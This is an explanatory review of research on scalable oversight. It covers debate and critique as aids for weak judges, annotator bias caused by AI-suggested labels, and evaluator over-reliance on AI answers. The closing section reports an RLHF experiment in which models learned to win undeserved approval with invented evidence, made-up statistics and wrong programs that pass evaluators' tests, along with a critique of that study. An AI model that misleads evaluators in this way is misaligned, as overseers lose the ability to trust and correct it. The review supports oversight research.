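| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.625 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gains in accuracy were smaller, between 7.6 and 10.9 points. Giving the larger Qwen judge a simpler prompt for the code problems reduced its macro-F1 gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

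In maths, debate beat consultancy significantly in two of the three pairings, but consultancy did worse there than showing the judge the solution with no arguments. Compared with the solution alone, debate helped only the larger Qwen pairing, by about five points. Much of debate's apparent success came from avoiding the harm that consultancy's one-sided defence did.

A commenter on the post objected that debate can score higher on macro-F1 even if both judges are guessing, because a judge that accepts and rejects in more balanced proportions gets a higher score. In reply, the researchers recalculated their results with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses at random, and the significant gains remained.

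Where debate helped on code and puzzles, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. How often they rejected correct ones barely changed. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the AI to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

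### An objection checked and an objection dismissed

The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* shows how a critique can change a verdict. One exercise is to produce a rooted tree, a set of points that branch out from a single root, with *n* points in all. A point's subtree consists of the point itself and everything that branches from it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to a given number *s*.

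The proposer's program declared the task impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. But the root's subtree contains all *n* points, and each of the other *n* − 1 points has a subtree of size at least 1, so the total can't be less than

*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

The total is smallest in a star, where every other point branches directly from the root. With three points, that total is 5. If someone asks for a total of 3, the program wrongly goes ahead because it checks whether the total is less than 3, not less than 5.

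Without a critic, the judge checked the program on the exercise's examples and one trivial case, none of which exposed the error. It listed these checks in a table and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge was given the correct minimum and a case in which the program would fail. It derived the minimum itself, worked through the case of three points and a total of 3, and rejected the program.

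In another exercise, from the gpt-oss pairing, the proposer's program gave the right answer for every *n* from 1 upwards but failed when *n* was 0. The critic correctly pointed this out. The judge made a table that included *n* = 0, but wrongly wrote there that the program treated zero as a special case. In fact, when *n* was 0 the loop never ran, so a variable kept its starting value of 1 and the program printed 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, although reading a few lines of code would have confirmed it.

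Elasky and colleagues describe the difference as whether a judge checks an objection against the problem or takes it as testimony, summarising it as another opinion and weighing it against the proposer's. Human evaluators face the same choice if they have the means to check, such as a dictionary for the critique of *embarazada*.

The researchers reviewed the transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done some of its own checking. In the three pairings that benefited on code and puzzles, the judge had done so in 91% to 100% of debates. In the gpt-oss pairing on code, the figure fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debate, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it fell from 67% to 53%. The judges in these last two pairings seem to have relied on a critic's arguments instead of checking for themselves.

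Debate also helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. Neither condition was met in those two pairings, and five pairings are too few to show which condition mattered more.

The rewritten post also weakens the case that checking made the difference. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view. Some of the drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But the transcript reviews had found checking in 98% of this same judge's correct verdicts in code debates.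 A judge can appear to check a solution and still adopt the critic's view, much as the first judge of the tree program filled in a table without testing anything that mattered.

If the judges were mostly deferring to the critic, developers could use the critic's verdict without running the judge. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors. A person might catch those errors, but might also give in to the critic more easily.

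### Do replies help?

In the pairings that benefited on code and puzzles, the debaters' replies made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique was therefore as good as a debate for labelling finished solutions, and it required less work.

Replies may matter more when an AI is learning to persuade the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training experiments in which one model, Alice, answered a problem and another, Bob, responded. Letting Alice reply to Bob did not help with the usual judge. With a deliberately weakened judge that Bob could easily sway, her reply made verdicts more reliable and raised the trained model's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the usual judge and no reply.

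The forum post *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* reports a similar result from experiments that generated many outputs and kept the one the judge liked best. This selection can favour outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses, and more rounds of debate reduced the problem where it occurred. But most of the benefit of debate came from having a fixed critic, and improving the critic along with the proposer made no clear difference.

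### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than a solution, a critique of a critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. They worked through 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects, mostly from Chinese examinations, with up to 20 minutes per question.

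Some people answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, people read two answers and two critiques, criticised the critiques and also gave their own answer.

A person at the last level benefits from the work of four others, so a fair comparison has to use five people for the other methods too. All five could answer the question and take a vote, or two could answer it and three could write critiques and vote.

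| Subject | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

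Accuracy rose with each level of critique, and people usually became faster and more confident. But having three people write critiques and vote produced most of the same improvement over a single critique. A critique of critiques scored 0 to 4 percentage points higher than that vote, a lead of at most two or three questions out of 64. A third level, tested only in English reading and mathematics, beat the best vote that took equal effort by a similar margin.

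The researchers then replaced the human answers and critiques with those of two AI models, on questions that the models answered better than the participants did.

| Questions and model | Person alone | AI's answers | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
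| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who judged the AI's answers did better than the AI in all four cases, even though they did worse than it when they worked alone. This is encouraging for assisted evaluation, although people beat the larger model on English by only one question. The evidence for adding further levels is much weaker. Judging critiques instead of answers helped in three of the four cases, but going one level further lowered accuracy in three of the four.

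Wen and colleagues also removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, the model was right at least some of the time, so a person comparing two of its answers often had a correct one to choose. Developers would most need a person to notice errors on the questions that the model always got wrong, which were excluded.

In a separate test with an AI judge, Qwen2.5 14B chose correctly 55.5% of the time when one answer was right and the other wrong. It scored 98.4% when both answers were right and 1.1% when both were wrong. Two further levels of critique raised its score on two wrong answers only to 1.3%. People would have to be much better than Qwen2.5 14B at rejecting two answers that agree for a longer chain of critiques to catch a mistake that the AI makes every time.

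## What helps people judge subtle or contested content?

It is harder to confirm that a remark is an insult than it is for a Python programmer to confirm a bug or a Spanish speaker to confirm a mistranslation. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a discussion between Wikipedia editors, in which one comment reads "Great argument!" An evaluator who sees only that comment will probably take it as praise. But the comment before it said "you're inherently stupid", so the reply is probably sarcastic.

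Two evaluators who have read both a comment and the reply to it may still disagree about whether the reply is rude. One may consider any sarcastic reply rude, and the other may think mild sarcasm is a fair answer to an insult. They understand the exchange equally well but apply different standards, so more information about the conversation won't resolve their disagreement.

The same thing happens when people judge an AI's answers. Writing in Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam imagines a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One evaluator passes the answer because everything in it is accurate. Another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. If both had missed the omission, they would have agreed on the wrong verdict.

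### Being unsure and disagreeing

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, distinguish ambiguity, which makes an individual unsure, from disagreement between people who may each be quite sure. To measure the two separately, they asked evaluators to mark a range on a toxicity scale instead of a single point. A comment's ambiguity is the average width of these ranges. Disagreement depends on how little the ranges overlap, with an adjustment because wide ranges overlap easily. On a scale from 0 to 1, one evaluator's agreement with another is

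overlap / width of own range − width of the other's range.

If one person marks 0.1 to 0.3 and another marks 0.2 to 0.4, the ranges overlap by 0.1, so their agreement is 0.1/0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the second person is just as sure but marks 0.7 to 0.9 instead, the ranges don't overlap and their agreement falls to −0.2.

Chen and Zhang tested one way to reduce ambiguity and another to reduce disagreement, using 50 comments from Wikipedia discussions. Showing evaluators the previous comment reduced ambiguity by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. They also had small groups discuss the comments and write guidelines, which they then gave to new evaluators. This reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth.

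A tenth of 50 comments is only five, and comments chosen for their extreme scores usually score less extremely the second time, even without an aid. But this drift would occur with either aid, and only the aid meant for each problem reduced that problem significantly.

When evaluators saw the comment preceding each of the 50 comments, average ambiguity fell but average disagreement rose by 3.5%. The rise was not significant by the researchers' standard. They suggest that the context may have brought out differences over what counts as toxic. This is plausible, because once people understand a remark, they can disagree about whether it is toxic. A developer who judged aids only by how much evaluators agree might therefore reject one that helped them understand the comments.

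### The previous comment

Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured how often seeing the conversation around a comment changes the label people give it. They gave 250 randomly chosen comments to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers averaged each group's scores to get a label.

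| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic without context** | 7 | 4 |
| **Not toxic without context** | 9 | 230 |

Context changed the label for 13 comments, or 5.2%. The share is small partly because most of the comments were harmless either way. Of the 16 comments that evaluators judged toxic in context, evaluators who didn't see the context missed nine. Another four were judged toxic only without context. One of them asked whether a flame on a gay pride emblem might suggest "Burn a gay". It looked hateful on its own, but someone had just asked how people might interpret the flame.

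Some of these changes may be due to chance, because different people judged the comments each time. If context made no difference, at least nine of the 13 changes would still be towards "toxic" about 13% of the time. A larger experiment gives better evidence that context makes more comments look toxic. People labelled 151 of 10,000 comments toxic when they had context, compared with 59 of another 10,000 when they didn't.

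Evaluators in the larger experiment agreed with each other about as much with context as without it. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.70 with context and 0.72 without. Evaluators without context can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all miss the sarcasm in "Great argument!" and judge it harmless.

In early trials, evaluators who saw additional earlier comments tended to ignore the context altogether, so the researchers showed only the previous comment and the title. To make evaluators read the previous comment, they asked whether it was more toxic than the one being judged, less toxic or equally toxic.

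### Slang, memes and history

Someone from outside a culture may need background knowledge as well as the previous comment. One Korean comment begins "The reason why Gag Concert has no choice but to fail," a joke similar to a sarcastic "Great argument!" Online, Koreans mention Gag Concert, a comedy show, to suggest that real events have become too absurd for comedians to compete with. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither of two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, could tell from an English translation whether the comment was offensive.

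The students also wrongly marked a comment about rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because of the words "root out". Koreans widely condemn those who collaborated with Japan's colonial rule, and Korean evaluators had not found the comment offensive. A more accurate translation would not have helped with either comment.

Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write background notes to fill such gaps. It picked out words and references that might need explaining, searched the web, and wrote a note from the results. The researchers told it to give only objective background and not to say whether the comment was offensive. The notes therefore resemble evidence-only assistance, although evaluators have to trust the AI's wording instead of reading quotations.

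Three non-Korean people judged 12 comments, first without notes and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%. The 22% is well below chance, probably because people could answer "I don't know", which didn't count as correct. The researchers hand-picked comments that required cultural knowledge, so the notes would probably help less with ordinary comments.

In a test on 171 comments, three copies of GPT-4o judged each comment first and agreed on 143. Three non-Korean people with notes decided the other 28 by majority vote. The system was right on 78% of the comments, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. But about nine of the 12 extra correct answers were among the 143 comments that the people never saw.

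People were right on 75% of the 28 comments they did see. The paper's text compares this with 43% for GPT-4o, but that was the worst of the three copies, and the others scored 57% and 61%. The paper's main results give GPT-4o alone 67%. With 28 comments, the difference between 67% and 75% is only about two comments.

The gold labels in this test came from majority votes among three Korean evaluators. All three copies of GPT-4o disagreed with the gold label on 31 comments, but on 17 of these, one evaluator had given the same answer as GPT-4o and been outvoted.

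Disagreements between evaluators can be mistakes or real differences, and sometimes the only way to find out is to ask. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for detecting hate speech in Southeast Asian languages, had evaluators discuss sentences they had disagreed about or found unnatural. Some Indonesian sentences turned out to be clumsy translations from English. In other cases, evaluators from Jakarta and Surabaya used words differently.

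Background notes can't remove differences of this kind, because people within a culture can disagree about the same remark. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) cites evidence that Americans agree more with Britons than with Singaporeans about hate speech. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the people they target, starts from the hypothesis that agreement will be low even within those communities. A note can explain that some people use a word affectionately and others find it hurtful, but the evaluator still has to decide how to handle that disagreement.

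Evaluators may also fail to notice that they need background. In *Harm or Humor* (2026), a study of offensive jokes, evaluators could look up any term or reference they didn't recognise. Lookups wouldn't help with the posts in *Activating the Annotator* (2026), which read like ordinary concerns about policy but borrow phrasing that circulates in hostile communities. An outsider recognises every word, so sees no reason to look anything up, and an AI that writes notes could miss the phrasing for the same reason.

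### A written definition

A written rule can make evaluators' labels consistent when they understand a remark but disagree about whether it is acceptable. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how detailed the rule has to be. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

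| What evaluators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help, apparently because people relied on their own views. The definition of toxicity that Pavlopoulos and colleagues used has the same weakness. It covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion, but it leaves people to decide whether a sarcastic reply to an insult counts.

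A detailed guide could include a sarcastic "Great argument!" as a borderline case and allow sarcasm about an argument but not about a person. Another guide could ban both. Evaluators using the same guide would agree about the comment, but the two groups would reach opposite verdicts.

Röttger and colleagues therefore want developers to decide in advance what the labels are for. A company that enforces a content policy needs evaluators to apply it regardless of their own views, so disagreement means someone misapplied the labeling guide or the guide is unclear. Researchers who want to know how different people see a remark should ask for personal views and keep the disagreements, though a disagreement could still be a mistake rather than a difference in views.

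A majority vote on personal views can discard the opinion of a minority who know more about the remark. Röttger and colleagues cite research showing that non-Black evaluators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most evaluators aren't Black, their misreading could become the gold label. A guide written without the people concerned could produce the same error, and its consistent labels would make the error harder to notice.

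Guides are also hard to write. One rule from Chen and Zhang's discussion groups was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic, but it applies to few comments. Another was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but evaluators can still disagree about whether "Great argument!" is condescending. Neither aid Chen and Zhang tested significantly reduced average disagreement when they applied it to every comment.

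*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that evaluators record which rule each label relies on. If two evaluators cite the same rule about condescension for opposite labels, the rule needs rewording. If they cite different rules, the guidelines may need to specify which one takes priority.

### When an AI suggests the label

Developers often try to save effort by having an AI propose labels for people to review. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 410 people. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, using 20 themes such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

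Some people worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as text below the excerpt or already highlighted on the form. Some of those shown the text were also told that the labels came from AI.

The suggestions didn't save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time may have been spent answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but there was no significant difference in how often they failed comprehension questions.

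Seeing GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on which labels people chose. Only 40% of the suggested labels had majority support among people working without help, compared with 81% to 87% among people who could see the suggestions. The share chosen by all five people rose from 8% without help to 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions. Evaluators agreed more in part because they had all seen the same suggestions, so their agreement was no longer evidence that they had independently reached the same view.

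This could change what someone learns from the conversations. Unassisted people found only four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which made data one of the most common personal motives. A health department that relied on the labels from the second group might publish more statistics, even though few residents had asked for any.

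The suggestions also made the AI look better. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when its labels were compared with those of unassisted people, but 0.79 when the same labels were compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. The same procedure raised the score of Llama 3.1, a Meta model, from 0.44 to 0.79.

Suppose a model and unassisted people agree about 70 of 100 remarks. If people who see the model's answers adopt them for half of the other 30, the model's agreement score rises to 85. It rises by the same amount whether the model corrected those people or misled them.

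Schroeder and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the labels were subjective and the evaluators were crowd workers with no particular connection to the conversations. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may well have been improvements. But a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, is useless if a model can raise its own score by influencing the people who label the correct answers.

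Taking the suggestions from a different model would probably not solve the problem. Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against labels from unassisted people. The two models' labels were closer to each other than either model's were to the people's, so suggestions from one model would probably raise the other's score too.

Developers can avoid this by having people record their own labels before they see any model's suggestions. Park and colleagues' gold labels came from an earlier Korean dataset, so GPT-4o's notes could not have influenced them. Schroeder and colleagues think that showing several alternatives or the model's confidence might also reduce the model's influence, but they didn't test either.

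### Debating contested facts

One way to avoid giving people a single suggestion is to show them two opposing answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had strong opinions about the subject. They recruited 34 people whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. They used 121 claims from a dataset in which experts had checked each one against scientific articles.

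General beliefs did not help people much in judging these claims. Someone who believes masks work may still not know whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Before receiving any assistance, people with mainstream views were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%.

Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the evaluator could question them. The comparison was consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side. Evaluators gave an answer before and after each session, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

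Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. The adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Final accuracy was therefore 15 points higher with debate than with the adviser among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was only about five points higher, and that difference was not statistically significant.

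The paper also reports how people answered when the adviser was right and when it was wrong. Combining those figures gives the following results:

| Aid | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser arguing for the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |

People followed the adviser whether it was right or wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would score about 70%, the same as with debate. An adviser that chose its own side might do better. The experiment therefore shows only that debate protects people better when they have no idea whether an adviser is reliable.

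When the adviser argued against a right answer, people with mainstream views kept it in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice about COVID-19 are also slower to trust an AI, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the adviser, which is worse than if they had always reported 50%.

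These claims were controversial, but each had an answer that researchers could check. Evidence could also help settle a debate about whether the writer of "Great argument!" was being sarcastic, because one side could quote the previous comment. But researchers would have no gold label for whether Wikipedia should allow sarcastic replies to insults, so they could not count a change of mind as a gain or a loss in accuracy.

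## When does assistance mislead the evaluator?

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells an English-speaking evaluator that *embarazada* means "embarrassed". The evaluator might accept this for at least four reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | What the evaluator does | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: deferring to a machine | Assumes that a computer knows Spanish | Finding out how often the assistant is wrong |
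| Confirmation bias: favouring what one already believes | Opens a dictionary, finds *embarazoso* ("embarrassing") and looks no further | Using the dictionary before hearing the assistant's answer |
| Saving effort | Leaves the dictionary closed because the pay is the same either way | Making the check quicker, or paying for accuracy |
| Persuasion | Believes a convincing but invented history of the word | Changing what developers reward the assistant for |

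The evaluator's verdict alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, and several can happen at once. Following the assistant sometimes makes sense, since someone who would score 55% alone should usually follow an assistant that is right 75% of the time. But an evaluator who always defers will never catch the assistant's errors.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned a chatbot scored lower than the chatbot's own 75%. The researchers had told all 192 participants that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each possible answer. The researchers hoped that considering both sides would weaken confirmation bias.

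| | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Confidence in the chatbot's answer, for someone who starts at 50% | 83% | 74% |

The figures in the second row are converted from log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which the researchers used to measure confidence. The log-odds that people gave the chatbot's answer rose by an average of 1.60 without the arguments and 1.07 with them.

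The arguments made people more cautious about the chatbot. They also made people more accurate on the questions it got wrong (*p* < 0.001), although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. The arguments gave no significant advantage overall. People who only had the conversation scored significantly below 75%, and people who also read the arguments did not, but the two groups' improvements didn't differ significantly.

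The published figures also show that people scored lower than the chatbot because they rejected more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. Each person faced exactly one question that the chatbot got wrong, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (37.5%). Their overall score of 71% implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 103 of the 576 questions that the chatbot got right. To match the chatbot, they would have needed to catch about 30 more errors or reject about 30 fewer correct answers.

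In 40 of the 72 successes, people caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at hiding its errors.

Reading both arguments also made people's stated confidence less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 (lower is better). This is probably because the chatbot was usually right, so people who trusted it more got better scores. A developer who chose between aids by this measure alone would pick the one that made people less wary.

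### Researching an answer already given

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, people stated their confidence before any help, after reading GPT-4's answer, and after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but as in the first study, people knew only that it was usually right.

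About half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the questions included what exactly *klaku* and *krixa* mean.

| What people used | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% | 6 points |
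| Online research only (a separate group of ten) | 73% | 12 points |

In the first wave of 67 people, those who received the research questions did slightly but significantly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The questions made them move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong.

The spread of scores may be more informative than the averages. Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would score exactly 75%, and most people who saw its answers finished within a few questions of that. Scores varied much more among the ten people who did only their own research. The best two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and the worst two scored 50.0% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if seeing GPT-4's answer pulls both good and bad researchers towards its score. A developer who showed evaluators the answer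 would then get better judgments from the bad researchers but worse ones from the good researchers, who were the most likely to catch GPT-4's errors.

Researching GPT-4's answers also made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suspect people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer, whether or not it supported the conclusion.

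Some increase would be reasonable even without any bias. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. If the research turns up no problem, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%.

A sensible person would therefore become a little more confident in many wrong answers, but some participants went much further. Recchia and colleagues quote one who found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The participant added that they could have put their confidence at 100%, which would make sense only if their research was certain to expose any error. Another participant hadn't understood the legal question and leaned towards GPT-4 on the grounds that AI is right more often than not, which is closer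 to automation bias.

An experiment could separate the two biases by having some evaluators do their research before they see the model's answer. The answer might still influence them, because they can often guess what the model would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human values. The model's general competence and the hopes of the company that built it may incline the evaluator to believe the claim before seeing any evidence.

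### When does the pair beat the better partner?

These results fit the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). In it, human-AI combinations tended to outperform the better partner working alone when that partner was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, combinations also did worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something.

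One likely reason is that a writer can keep the good parts of an AI's draft and replace the rest, but someone choosing between two answers can't combine them. They have to know which partner to believe, and people who know less than the AI often can't tell.

Judging an AI's output is a decision, and assistance is most needed when the AI knows more than the evaluator, so evaluators are in the least favourable position on both counts. But doing better than the stronger partner alone is a demanding standard. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, assisted people did worse than the chatbot but 16 points better than they had alone. That is a gain for a developer whose alternative is an unassisted evaluator, but not for one who could use the AI's answer.

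### Is checking worth the effort?

People may also accept wrong answers because checking them seems to take more effort than it is worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. In most of the experiments, participants had to find the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. They followed wrong answers less often when the explanation was easier to check than the maze was to solve, and when they could earn more by being right.

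The second Recchia study gives an idea of the sums involved. In its second wave, people earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Suppose careful research would catch half of GPT-4's errors. Compared with copying, it would then earn

25% × 50% × $15 = $1.88

per question on average. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same research would earn about 38 cents. The better the assistant, the less an evaluator gains by checking it, so its remaining errors may be the likeliest to get through. The developer may lose far more than 38 cents from each of them, because a model trained on a wrong judgement can repeat the mistake many times.

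Offering evaluators more money has done little so far, which suggests that lack of effort is not the whole problem. Recchia and colleagues told half of the people in their first study about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning, and this had no significant effect. However, the bonus was hard to earn. GPT-3.5, imitating a participant's method of questioning the chatbot, had to improve from 75% to 85% on other questions, and the best participant's method reached 84.9%. Double pay also failed to prevent over-reliance in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

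The $15 bonus looks a little more promising, because the research questions no longer lowered accuracy in the wave that offered it. However, that wave was small and had different instructions, and people's confidence in wrong answers still rose. Paying people more can make them try harder, but it can't help someone who doesn't know how to check a point of evidence law.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

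Another remedy is to make people think before they can defer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this on 199 people. Participants either had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

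People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they might do little for the evaluators who most need help. Deciding twice also takes longer, and someone who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it against good advice.

Asking people to decide before they see the model's answer is not enough by itself to stop them from deferring to it. In both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, people first had to state their own answer and confidence, and they still deferred. A first guess about Lojban grammar from someone who has never seen the language is little better than chance, so they have no reason to hold on to it. Deciding first probably works better when people know enough about the subject to form a view worth defending.

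### Training for approval

An assistant can also mislead people because its training rewarded it for winning their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, probably the best-known experiment on this, trained small models to write programs or to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer. Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

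| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

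The models barely became more accurate, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. People used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540), so laziness doesn't explain why they approved more.

Training changed the model's outputs. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed that something was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. Incorrect programs written before training usually failed the first of these tests, but some written after training passed them all.

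Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined its code and found that the story models had almost no chance to learn to answer correctly. The training code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could only reward answers for sounding right.

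Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model. They gave both the model and the reward model whole stories, and let the model reason before it answered. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the score for guessing. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, so access to the whole story accounted for most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human part of the study.

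The original researchers reply to the critique in a forum version of it, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

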